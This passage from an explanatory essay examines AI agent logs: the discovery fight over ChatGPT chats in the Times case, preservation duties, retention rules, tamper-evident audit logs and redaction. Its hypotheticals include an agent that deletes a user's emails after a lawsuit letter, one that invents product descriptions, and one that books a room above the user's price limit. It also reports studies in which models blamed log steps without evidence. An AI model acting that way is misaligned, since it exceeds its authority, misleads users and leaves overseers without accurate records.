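OpenAI (2025) had made four main objections in a December brief. It said that the users were not parties and had no chance to object, and that a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after the name is removed. It also said that Wang had ignored the less intrusive search, and that she had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chats with an AI tool, which contained the same kind of sensitive material.

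The complaint about the Times is weaker than it sounds. According to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025), the court found those chats irrelevant to the main copyright questions and too costly to review for privilege. But the Times could make that argument because it was a party to the case. ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI, which shared their interests only while it wanted to keep the logs from the publishers.

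On the search, Stein said that no authority required the least burdensome method. On privacy, OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision about wiretap recordings. Stein found the comparison poor because the people recorded hadn't known anyone was listening, while ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. Six months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court rejected much the same reasoning about phone users. *Chatrie* concerns government searches, so it doesn't directly undermine Stein's ruling, but the fact that users shared their data voluntarily now looks like a weak reason to give chats less protection.

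### What happened to the safeguards

Two of the three safeguards soon became weaker. OpenAI had delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per chat. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions, quotes Wang as calling the result "unusable" at a hearing on 15 January. A week later, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions than the one it had produced when Stein ruled. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, more than four times the number in the sample, from before OpenAI had a filter to block copied text.

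Controls also limit how the plaintiffs' side reads the chats. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that they are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant.

In their July 2026 motion, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of chats after the Times sued and of continuing to delete chats after the May 2025 order. As evidence, they note that OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the sample, about 5%, because they no longer existed. Wang said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). News outlets have not reported a ruling.

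OpenAI fought to withhold the sample of 20 million chats but now uses it as a defence. In October 2026 the company told Stein that its expert had found 24 instances of word-for-word copying in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers, who had sought the sample, have asked Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on it because they say the deletions distorted it. Hendrix reports that in November Stein was preparing to consider whether he could decide the fair use question without a trial.

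### What this means for someone who deletes a chat

OpenAI did not give deleted chats to The New York Times under either order. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The deleted chats that OpenAI set aside in 2025 are a separate collection, and in October 2025 the company said it was not giving them to anyone "at this time".

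The case shows that a court can suspend a provider's promise to delete because of a dispute that has nothing to do with the user. OpenAI's terms had always made an exception for legal requirements, though few users would have guessed that a newspaper's copyright claim could trigger it. The publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and they wanted the chats to measure what ChatGPT copies, so the case doesn't show courts using deleted chats against the people who wrote them.

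A preserved chat is still a risk because someone else could obtain it. OpenAI says it can use the stored data only to meet legal obligations, but those include complying with search warrants.

The court's safeguards would also protect Mara much less. They suit a case in which the plaintiffs want to know what millions of people do and don't care who any of them are. The buyer of the cracked bicycle wants one log because it is Mara's. A judge can't protect Mara by shrinking the sample or removing her name, so the protective order is the only safeguard left.

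### When a user has to stop deleting

Mara must keep the log once she can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if no judge has ordered her to. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a case quoted in the publishers' motion, a federal judge in New York wrote that a company in this position must suspend its routine deletion and issue a "litigation hold," an instruction to keep the relevant records.

A company doesn't have to keep everything its staff type into AI tools. Arnold & Porter advises companies to find out which employees with relevant information used AI, which tools they used and where the data is stored. It then advises them to keep the prompts, outputs and minimal logs that relate to the dispute.

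OpenAI had a duty to preserve chats because it was a defendant. Mara's provider would not be a party to the buyer's lawsuit, so it could normally keep deleting her log on schedule until it received a subpoena or court order. If the provider deletes entries after 30 days and the buyer's letter arrives three weeks after the sale, she has about nine days to export the log or switch deletion off.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence in federal court. It applies if a party should have preserved the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. The penalty then depends on what the court finds:

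- **The loss harmed the other side.** The judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm and no more, such as letting the buyer tell the jury that the log is missing.
- **The party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.** The judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case in the other side's favour.

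The severe penalties therefore require intent, and forgetting a setting isn't enough. A party that disobeys a preservation order can face similar penalties under Rule 37(b) without a finding of intent, and the publishers invoke both rules against OpenAI. State courts have their own rules, and New York's allow a jury to draw an adverse inference even from negligent destruction. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

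An agent that deletes automatically is risky for its user because the deletion continues unless somebody stops it. During litigation over Google's app store, the company's software deleted many staff chats after 24 hours unless employees turned the history on, a choice Google left to them. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats, and he later told a jury it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt the company. A court would probably be more forgiving of Mara, who has no legal department, but she couldn't claim that she had no control over the deletion if she could have stopped it with one click.

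Agents can also destroy evidence outside their own logs. Suppose Mara had once told her agent to clear old sales correspondence from her mailbox every month. After the letter arrives, the agent follows that instruction and deletes the buyer's emails. She gave the instruction innocently, so it is weak evidence of intent, but she still failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the emails. If the agent also noted that "the user would be better off without these", the buyer's lawyer would quote the note as proof of what Mara wanted. The deletion exception in the June draft of the AI AGENT Act would not help her, because it does not change her own duty to preserve evidence.

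Deleting a record late often fails to protect the user because some other record mentions it. The Michigan tyre salesman's former employer, for example, found his chat about a deleted email.

Zero retention avoids most of these problems if the user chooses it early. The duty to preserve covers records that exist, and courts don't normally make people create new ones. In one exception, in 2007, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start preserving data that its servers held only briefly in memory. A user who switches to zero retention right after receiving a lawyer's letter will also have trouble justifying the change.

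### Retention rules that pull apart

A provider that wants to choose a lawful retention period has to reconcile rules with different aims:

| Rule | How long the provider keeps the log | What happens if a court wants it kept longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At least six months | No conflict, since the Act sets a minimum |
| EU data-protection law | No longer than the purpose requires | There is an exception for legal claims, but its reach is uncertain |
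| Foushee's chatbot bill | At most five years, or until the user asks for deletion | The five-year limit gives way, but the duty to delete on request has no stated exception |
| OpenAI's consumer terms, October 2025 | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The terms give way |
| OpenAI's zero-retention API terms, October 2025 | Not at all | There is normally nothing to keep |

The European rules conflict less than they appear to. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and a provider with a legal duty to keep a log has a good reason to keep it that long. Keeping it longer is harder to justify. An American lawsuit is harder to reconcile with the GDPR, because the exception for legal claims was not obviously meant to cover the chats of millions of people outside the case. That may be why the October 2025 agreement fully restored deletion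 rights for European users but not for Americans.

Representative Valerie Foushee's July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), defines a chatbot broadly enough to cover most agents that take instructions in ordinary language. It would let providers keep chats for up to five years and require them to delete chats on request. The duty to delete on request would protect users far more, because five years is long enough for most lawsuits over a sale. But the bill's exception for retention "otherwise required by law" applies only to the five-year limit. Under the bill, a provider in OpenAI's position in May 2025 would have faced a court order to keep deleted chats and a federal statute requiring it to delete them, with damages of up to $10,000 for each violation. Judges would probably read an exception into the statute, but Congress could write one itself.

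The bill would also stop a "Government entity" from compelling a provider to produce chat logs without a warrant under the federal wiretap law. That standard is stricter than the one for an ordinary search warrant, because investigators must generally show that ordinary methods have failed or would be unlikely to work. The bill doesn't define a government entity, so it is unclear whether the limit would apply to a court enforcing a private subpoena. Even if it did, the buyer could probably get the log from Mara, because the bill gives her the right to download it and she would have to produce what she can download.

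OpenAI offers zero retention, seemingly the strongest protection on the list, to businesses that build on its API. Individuals can't simply opt in. It also covers only OpenAI's copy of the data. An agent that works for several hours has to store its progress somewhere, and its developer may log every step. Users of an agent that runs on a zero-retention model therefore also need to know what the developer keeps.

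### A lawsuit in month 4 and a safety fault in month 8

Suppose Mara's agent starts work on the day she sells the bicycle and continues to run her business afterwards. The buyer sues in month 4. In month 8, the provider discovers that its agents have been inventing descriptions of second-hand goods, and its engineers want to know when this began. Assume the provider deletes each entry when it reaches the age limit, Mara doesn't ask for earlier deletion, and nobody exports a copy. Any preservation order arrives in month 4 and covers both existing and new entries.

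| Retention period | Log that exists in month 4 | Log that exists in month 8 without an order | Log that exists in month 8 with an order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 days | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30 days | Months 3–4, sale lost | Months 7–8, sale lost | Months 3–8, sale lost |
| 6 months | Months 0–4, including the sale | Months 2–8, sale lost | Months 0–8, including the sale |
| 5 years | Months 0–4, including the sale | Months 0–8, including the sale | Months 0–8, including the sale |

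If the provider deletes logs after 30 days, the order comes too late to save the record of the sale. It only preserves several more months of records about Mara's later affairs, which have little to do with the bicycle. A judge could avoid this by ordering the provider to keep only entries about the sale, but would first have to find out whether any exist.

Six months is the only period for which the sale record's survival until month 8 depends on the order. Even then, the engineers trying to fix the agent may not be able to use it. If the provider locks preserved data away as OpenAI did, only its legal and security staff can open it, and only to meet legal obligations. The log would be available to the buyer's lawyer but not to the engineers, unless the judge allowed both uses.

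No retention period in the table gives the engineers the sale record while keeping it from the buyer, because a record kept long enough to help the engineers in month 8 would still exist when the buyer sues in month 4. Short retention works much better when somebody finds faults quickly. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack within about a week, so a 30-day log would have covered the attack itself, but not the start of the activity that led to it, in May.

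## Can auditors check an agent without exposing its user?

A retention period controls only how long a log exists. During that time, anyone with access can usually read all of it. Cryptography gives finer control because, with the right design, an auditor can confirm that a log is genuine without reading it, or read three entries out of a thousand without seeing the rest. It protects users much less against a court, because a judge can order whoever holds the key to use it.

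### How an auditor can detect an edit

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

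h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting fingerprint. Suppose the agent told Mara the crack was probably only in the paint, and the provider regrets it. Weeks later, an employee rewrites entry 4 so that the agent appears to have told her to see a mechanic. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Fingerprint stored that morning | Fingerprint an auditor calculates after the edit |
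| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, Mara's question | 7c1 | 7c1 |
| 4, the agent's answer | e05 | 92b |
| 5, the agent's written reasoning | 4d8 | 1fa |

The auditor finds a mismatch at entry 4 and at every entry after it. To hide the edit, the employee would have to replace every stored fingerprint from entry 4 onwards. The chain would then look intact, and the auditor could discover the edit only by comparing the new fingerprints with an old one that someone else had kept. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions from outside the agent's computer. The system therefore lets operators deposit the latest fingerprint in external storage where nobody can overwrite it. That one fingerprint covers every entry before it without revealing any of them.

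A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the agent had written a false account of its search, the chain would protect it just as well as a true one.

### Proving one entry without showing the others

Suppose Mara wants to prove that she asked for an honest description (entry 1) without showing the buyer anything else. A hash tree makes this possible. The software computes a fingerprint of each of her eight entries, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains. It deposits the root with an outsider on the morning of the sale.

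Mara then gives entry 1 to the buyer's expert, along with three fingerprints: one for entry 2, a combined one for entries 3 and 4, and a combined one for entries 5 to 8. The expert fingerprints entry 1, combines it with the other three in order, and compares the result with the deposited root. If they match, entry 1 was in the log that morning.

Each level of the tree halves the number of fingerprints, so the proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n fingerprints, which is 3 for Mara's eight entries and 20 for a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Twenty fingerprints take up 640 bytes, less than a short email. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

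Short entries need extra protection because their contents can be guessed. To prove entry 1, Mara had to reveal the fingerprint of entry 2, which covers the emails her agent opened. If that entry contained only a sender's name, the buyer's expert could fingerprint the name of every clinic in town and look for a match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before fingerprinting it. The expert would then also have to guess the salt, which isn't feasible. Mara reveals an entry's salt only when she reveals the entry.

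### Agent Flight Recorder and related systems

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a working prototype that combines hash chains and hash trees. For each action, the prototype records what the agent proposed, which automatic rules checked the proposal, who approved it, what actually ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent had used, the software version, and any other agent that had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Bengio and colleagues recommend keeping the reasoning. Under the Flight Recorder's design, the log would not include the agent's guess about Mara's motives, so a safety investigator would have to work without that information.

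The recorder encrypts the contents of each action and stores them separately. The hash chain and tree hold only a short record with a fingerprint of the contents and some readable details, such as the time and the tool's name. After each batch of actions, 100 in the main tests, the recorder publishes a root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Each action has its own decryption key, so the operator can, for example, unlock three of 1,000 actions for an auditor and keep the rest encrypted.

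Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the prototype mostly on invented workloads:

- **Speed and size.** Recording an action took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272.
- **Cost.** Publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.
- **Tampering.** They altered a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits, missing the one to the final entry because no later fingerprint depended on it. Adding the tree exposed all ten. Only the published roots exposed an operator who kept two versions of the log for different readers.
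- **Searching.** A text search for one safety check returned 79 results, of which one was relevant. A search by field returned only the right one.

Precise search helps privacy as well as convenience, because an auditor who can look up a specific fact has less reason to read through the rest of a user's records. The overhead of these features is too low to explain why ordinary products lack them.

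The separate keys are less useful against a court, because anyone who obtains the key to a batch can derive the keys to every action in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that selective disclosure works in a cooperative audit, "not under compelled full disclosure". A careful judge could still order only the keys to the eight entries from the morning of the sale, so that the buyer's lawyer could not read the other 92 actions in the batch.

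Some researchers want auditors to check agents without reading any log entries. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Jing and Qi (2025) built a system, described in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, in which agents exchange messages and later send an outside auditor proofs about the messages' format and the amount of text the model processed. Checking these proofs took less than 4.14% of the total resources used for communication. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) points out that this method hides the messages from the auditor but not from the other agent in the conversation.

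This kind of proof suits billing disputes because a number is either right or wrong. Proving that a listing described a bicycle honestly would be far harder, since someone would first have to define "honestly" as a calculation. The proof would also be only as reliable as the hidden data. If the agent had never recorded a crack in the bicycle, a proof that the listing matched its records would be valid but misleading.

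### Who holds the log and who holds the key

These tools fit into several designs, which differ in what an auditor can read and whom a court would have to ask.

| Design | What a safety auditor sees | What the buyer's lawyer can get, and from whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider keeps a readable log | Everything | Relevant entries from Mara, and possibly from the provider |
| Mara keeps an encrypted log and deposits its fingerprints elsewhere | Whatever Mara unlocks, with proof that nobody has changed it | Relevant entries from Mara, and only fingerprints from anyone else |
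| The provider keeps a record of the agent's conduct, and Mara keeps what she and the agent wrote | The agent's actions, times and approvals | Mara's question only from Mara, and the actions possibly from the provider too |
| The model and the log stay on Mara's computer | Nothing, unless Mara exports it | Relevant entries from Mara, and nothing from the provider |
| The provider keeps only totals for many users | How often agents make a certain mistake | Nothing about this sale from the provider |

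The designs mainly protect Mara from people outside the lawsuit, such as hackers, curious employees, advertisers, and investigators who would otherwise go to the provider without telling her.

Even if the log is encrypted with a key that only Mara holds, she must trust the provider not to keep another copy, because the model normally runs on the provider's servers and has to read her question to answer it. Auditors can also read only the logs that users choose to unlock. If only users with nothing to hide unlock theirs, auditors will learn little about agents that helped somebody cheat.

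If Mara runs the model on her own computer, the provider has no copy. Zhang's system, PunkGo, runs on the user's hardware and records an agent's actions in a hash tree. Recording an action took about a millisecond. Zhang considers a complete history of what an agent did to be the user's right. But someone with full control of the computer can stop the software, change the database and rebuild the tree, and Zhang says PunkGo does not defend against this. The buyer would therefore have no reason to trust Mara's copy unless she had deposited a root before the dispute. PunkGo also doesn't normally record actions it blocks for lack of permission, which a safety auditor would particularly want to see.

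Separating conduct from content seems the most practical design for routine audits. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a general record that contains fingerprints and redacted summaries and points to fuller logs with stricter access rules. The system can also record who exported what, so a user could later learn who had read the fuller log. Some entries are both conduct and content. The words "no damage", for example, are both something the agent did and something it wrote. Giving each entry its own key helps because nobody then has to classify every entry permanently as conduct or content.

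Auditors expose individual users least when they see only totals for many users. Suppose a provider's software compares 10,000 listings with what sellers told their agents and counts 300 contradictions. The engineers would know they had a serious fault without reading about any individual sale. The software could also use differential privacy, which adds a small random error to the count so that nobody could work out whether it included a particular person's listing. The software would still have to read the listings, ideally on each user's device. A total could replace Mara's log for some safety research but not for a lawsuit, because it can't show whether she or the agent was to blame for her listing.

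### When a court orders the user to unlock the log

Encryption gives Mara little protection in the buyer's civil case, because a judge can order her to unlock the log and penalise her if she refuses. She can invoke her right under the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment not to testify against herself only if her answer might expose her to prosecution. Even then, a civil jury can usually hold her refusal against her.

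The protection is stronger in a criminal investigation. Police with a warrant may be able to seize the encrypted file but not read it. The Fifth Amendment doesn't protect the words in the log, because nobody forced Mara to write them. It may protect the act of handing over the log, since doing so would confirm that it exists, that she has it and that it is genuine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection for Acts of Production*, the privilege can cover the act if it is a personal, compelled and incriminating communication.

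The wording of a demand therefore matters. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of charges that prosecutors had built on papers a man produced under a very broad subpoena. The Daily Journal's *Taking the Fifth with documents* explains that the Court considered his response "tantamount to answering a series of interrogatories", because he had to work out which papers existed and find them. A demand for everything Mara has ever told an agent about money would be more like that subpoena than a demand for ten minutes of one log would.

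Prosecutors can answer with the foregone-conclusion rule. If the government already knows that certain documents exist, that the person has them and that they are genuine, handing them over tells it nothing new, so the privilege doesn't apply. Courts disagree about how this rule works for passwords:

- **Indiana.** The state's highest court ruled in *Seo v. State* (2020) that unlocking a phone communicates at least three things: that the suspect knows the password, that the files exist and that the suspect possessed them. The state must already know all three, as Techdirt's *Indiana Supreme Court Says Compelled Decryption Of Smartphones Violates The Fifth Amendment* (2020) reports.
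- **New Jersey.** In *State v. Andrews*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2020) looked at the passcodes instead of the files. The state could show that they existed and that the defendant had them, so it could compel him to disclose them.
- **Utah.** The state's highest court held that telling the police a passcode is protected, and that prosecutors may not use a suspect's refusal in front of the jury, according to Criminal Legal News.

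EFF's *Sneed v. Illinois* (2023), a brief by a digital-rights group, reports that some courts doubt the foregone-conclusion rule covers passcodes at all, and that those that apply it disagree about what the government must already know. The Indiana approach seems better for a log like Mara's. Police would nearly always know that an account's owner can open it, so under New Jersey's approach the privilege would rarely protect anyone whose ownership was clear.

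Courts also disagree about fingerprint and face locks. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in *United States v. Brown* that officers had violated a suspect's rights by making him unlock his phone with his fingerprint. Arnold & Porter's *When Your Fingers Do the Talking* (2025) explains that the court saw this as compelled testimony because he had revealed how to open the phone. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had decided the opposite in *United States v. Payne*. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* says that court compared the unlocking to a blood test because officers used the suspect's fingerprint and he said nothing. The facts differ enough that the two rulings may be compatible, but NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association, says courts have split on "nearly every aspect" of the subject. A passcode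 that exists only in Mara's memory would give her the strongest protection.

A user shouldn't use a duress passcode that destroys the log. US prosecutors have charged Samuel Tunick of Atlanta with giving border officers a passcode that wiped his phone. SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026) describes the case as probably the first of its kind in America. Tunick is fighting the charge and argues that the seizure was unlawful.

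Giving the key to a company doesn't help either. Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, and neither do employees acting as keepers of company records. Krafton's chief executive, for example, could not have used the privilege to withhold a company agent's log from prosecutors.

A legal duty to keep logs could further weaken the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that the privilege doesn't cover records that government regulations require people to keep, according to an NCJRS summary. The case concerned a wholesaler under wartime price controls, so the rule fits a regulated business better than a private person selling one bicycle. Still, if Congress required users to keep agent logs, prosecutors would have a new argument for reading them.

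### Tamper evidence also strengthens the case against the user

Without a hash chain, Mara's lawyer could suggest that someone at the provider had altered her question about the crack. That suggestion fails if the provider published a root at 09:12 that morning. Since 2017, a federal rule of evidence has also let a party authenticate copied electronic data with an expert's written certificate, usually based on matching hashes, instead of calling a witness.

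Published fingerprints might even weaken Mara's Fifth Amendment claim. The amendment can protect the act of producing a log because that act confirms to the government that the log exists and is genuine. A dated root that prosecutors can link to her agent would already show that some log existed, and would let them check whether the version they obtained is genuine. No court seems to have considered this argument, but it follows naturally from the foregone-conclusion rule.

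The same features help Mara, because the provider can't secretly remove the agent's baseless reassurance. But proof that an entry is in the log doesn't show whether the person presenting it chose fairly. The buyer's lawyer could present the damaging entries, each with a valid proof, and leave out Mara's request for honesty. Gaps in the entry numbers would show the jury that something was missing, but not what it was. A fingerprint also can't make the agent's guess about Mara's motives more accurate, though a juror might easily take "verified" to mean "true".

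Deletion becomes visible too. *aiAuthZ* describes a design in which the software erases the encrypted contents of old entries, keeps their fingerprints and outcomes, and adds an entry that records the erasure. Anyone can still check the chain, but nobody can recover what Mara wrote. If the software erased her question on schedule before the buyer complained, the dated entry would help show that she had nothing to do with it. The entry would also prove when the erasure happened if she ordered it the day after the buyer's letter.

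### What redaction takes away from the auditor

Companies that share logs with outsiders often black out names and messages first. Without the messages, an auditor may see that something went wrong but not whether the user gave a bad instruction or the agent mishandled a good one.

Zhu and Pu (2026) measured this loss in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They generated 312 agent logs, 216 of them with a planted fault. In each faulty run, the agent had to update one record, such as an order, but an early step selected a reference to the wrong record. The later steps worked correctly on that record until a final check failed. They asked five recent models whether each run had failed and where the fault began.

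Models given the full log found exactly where the failure began in 34% to 97% of faulty runs. They still recognised most failures when the content was blacked out, but found the starting point at most 0.5% of the time. They did no better with a log limited to basic fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions. When Zhu and Pu restored everything except the record of which reference the agent had chosen, none of the models found any starting points.

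Some models also blamed a step with no basis. Zhu and Pu showed the models pairs of logs that looked identical after redaction but had faults in different places, and let them answer that the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max blamed a step every time, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases. An AI auditor reading a redacted version of Mara's log might confidently attribute "no damage" to her.

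Fuller logs also help investigators diagnose natural failures, which are messier than planted ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. An automated investigator found the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs when it had full logs, and in 17% when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were removed. Even with full logs, it failed to find that step in most runs, so exposing a user's private data does not guarantee that an auditor can explain a failure.

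Redaction interferes less with an audit when the auditor has a simpler question. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) found that replacing names, emails and phone numbers barely affected a method for identifying which of several agents had written a passage. *RedAct* (2026) kept 91.0% to 96.6% of selected audit evidence, such as tool names and final answers, after removing other material. But it was designed to hide a company's working methods from imitators rather than to hide a user's affairs.

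An auditor may need to know only how two pieces of information relate. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented business data. In some faulty runs, an agent returned the wrong customer's records. To notice the mistake, an engineer must know that the records don't belong to the customer in the request, but doesn't need to know who either customer is. The study therefore tried logs that stated only whether the customers matched ("comparison facts"), and logs that replaced each customer with a consistent pseudonym. A diagnostic program read each version and proposed a repair.

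| Version of the log | Faulty runs with correct output after diagnosis, of 210 | Runs that exposed the customer's full identifier, of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full log | 210 | 240 |
| Automatic redaction of emails and similar patterns | 140 | 163 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

Ordinary redaction removed the comparison that the engineer needed but left customers' addresses in encoded form elsewhere in the log. A matching program could combine such remnants to identify the right customer in 225 of the 240 runs. A separately written diagnostic program, tested on 42 other faulty runs, succeeded in 39 when the log contained comparison facts and in all 42 when it contained pseudonyms. The best version of the log therefore depends partly on who will use it.

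Numbers in a log can identify people even after their names are removed. Someone who already knew how many rows of data each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version of the log they read. Removing some of the counts from the comparison facts prevented this without spoiling any repairs. Similarly, an outsider who knew when Mara posted her listing might identify her anonymized log by its timestamps.

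For Mara's log, a useful comparison fact would be that the listing contradicted the user's instruction about the item's condition. An engineer could use it to count the agent's false descriptions without reading her question or learning about the clinic. But whoever writes that fact has to read the full log and judge what "honestly" required, which is much harder than checking whether two customer numbers match. If the provider does this, it is judging whether its own agent was at fault, so an independent examiner should be able to check the fact against the original log.

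The buyer needs different evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised it. The paper calls for systems that can extract "the minimum evidence needed for a dispute". In a fraud case against Mara, that minimum would probably include her question about the crack.

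## Do users gain or lose from a complete record?

A complete log hurts Mara in the buyer's case, but it may be a user's best evidence in a dispute with the company that runs their agent. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

Suppose Mara says she set a limit of $250 a night, but the agent booked a non-refundable room at $640. A log showing her instruction, the price in the agent's tool call and no approval from her would prove that the agent exceeded its authority. Without the log, the provider could say that she had only asked for a good hotel. If that is all she typed, the log helps the provider, because a vague request gives the agent more discretion.

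Proving the agent's mistake doesn't settle who pays for the room. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user, and that existing rules on unauthorised payments fit agents poorly. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the person using the card appeared to have authority. If a customer gives someone their debit card details, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. It's unclear whether software counts as a "person" under either rule. The hotel saw an ordinary booking and never knew about the limit. Mara's best claim may therefore be against the provider, whose terms probably cap what it owes her.

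A short record would be enough for this dispute. Mara needs her instruction, the booking and any approval, but not a list of every email the agent opened or its guesses about which hotels she likes.

### Chat records against the provider: *Raine v. OpenAI*

Other claims do depend on a nearly complete record. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents then found thousands of pages of his conversations with ChatGPT, according to *Parents Sue OpenAI Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The conversations had begun with schoolwork and moved on to very personal subjects. His parents sued the company and Sam Altman in *Raine v. OpenAI* for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product.

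The complaint relies on patterns across months of chats. It alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Nobody could make that argument from a few saved excerpts. If Adam had used a setting that kept no history, his parents might never have learned they had a claim.

OpenAI uses the same record in its defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that a full reading shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI calls the passages in the complaint selective and says it gave the court the transcripts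 under seal. By December 2025, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Both sides have good reason to want the whole conversation. The count of 1,275 mentions sounds damning and the count of 100 referrals sounds reassuring, but only the full text shows how many of the mentions were attempts to dissuade Adam and what the chatbot wrote between the referrals. The user also clearly loses privacy, because a claim about a chatbot's effect on someone's mind makes almost everything that person typed relevant. Adam could not be asked what he wanted to keep private.

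### When a recorder helps the driver

A recorder can also help a driver accused of a crime. ESi's *Analysis of ECM Data Showed Truck Driver Properly Maneuvered* describes a lorry that hit black ice while going downhill at night, slid sideways into the oncoming lane and killed the driver of a pickup truck. Prosecutors charged the lorry driver with criminally negligent homicide. The defence hired ESi, an engineering firm, which analysed data from the lorry and concluded that the driver had handled it properly. Because ESi was working for the defence, its analysis shows how a driver can use recorded data but is not an independent finding that the driver was innocent.

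A better-documented example is *Mobley v. State*, a Georgia case in which data from Victor Mobley's car shifted much of the blame away from the other driver, who had died. The record that helped that driver belonged to Mobley, though. Mara might also need someone else's log, such as one showing that the buyer's agent noticed the crack in her photographs and told the buyer about it.

Recorded data may also clear the company rather than the person. After a Tesla hit a tree in Spring, Texas, in 2021 and killed both occupants, the police said they thought nobody had been in the driver's seat, and many people blamed Tesla's Autopilot. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot vindicated by event data in highly publicized fatal crash* reports that data from the car's recorder contradicted the police account. Federal investigators found that the driver's seat had been occupied and that someone had pressed the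 accelerator almost to the floor. An agent's log could do the same for a provider by showing that the user ignored a clear warning.

### Getting the record from an opponent

In a dispute with the provider, a user usually starts with the copy in their own account. OpenAI handles users' requests for their own data separately from subpoenas. But an exported conversation may leave out the company's standing instructions to the agent, any safety alerts, and the model version. ComplexDiscovery notes that some logs record only that a service answered, not which model version did. With such a log, a user may be unable to show that an update caused a fault.

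A user who sues the provider can demand this material in discovery. The Stored Communications Act isn't much of an obstacle, since it allows disclosure with the user's consent. Massachusetts' highest court held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) that a dead user's representatives can consent on the user's behalf. The provider may object that its instructions are trade secrets, but a judge can order it to show them only to the user's lawyers.

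The cost of discovery is a bigger obstacle. Months of discovery can be worth paying for in a wrongful death claim, but not in a dispute over a $640 hotel room. Small claims courts allow little or no discovery, and many consumer contracts require private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower than in court. In either dispute, the provider can read its whole log on the first day. Users would benefit most from complete logs if they automatically received a usable copy before anything went wrong.

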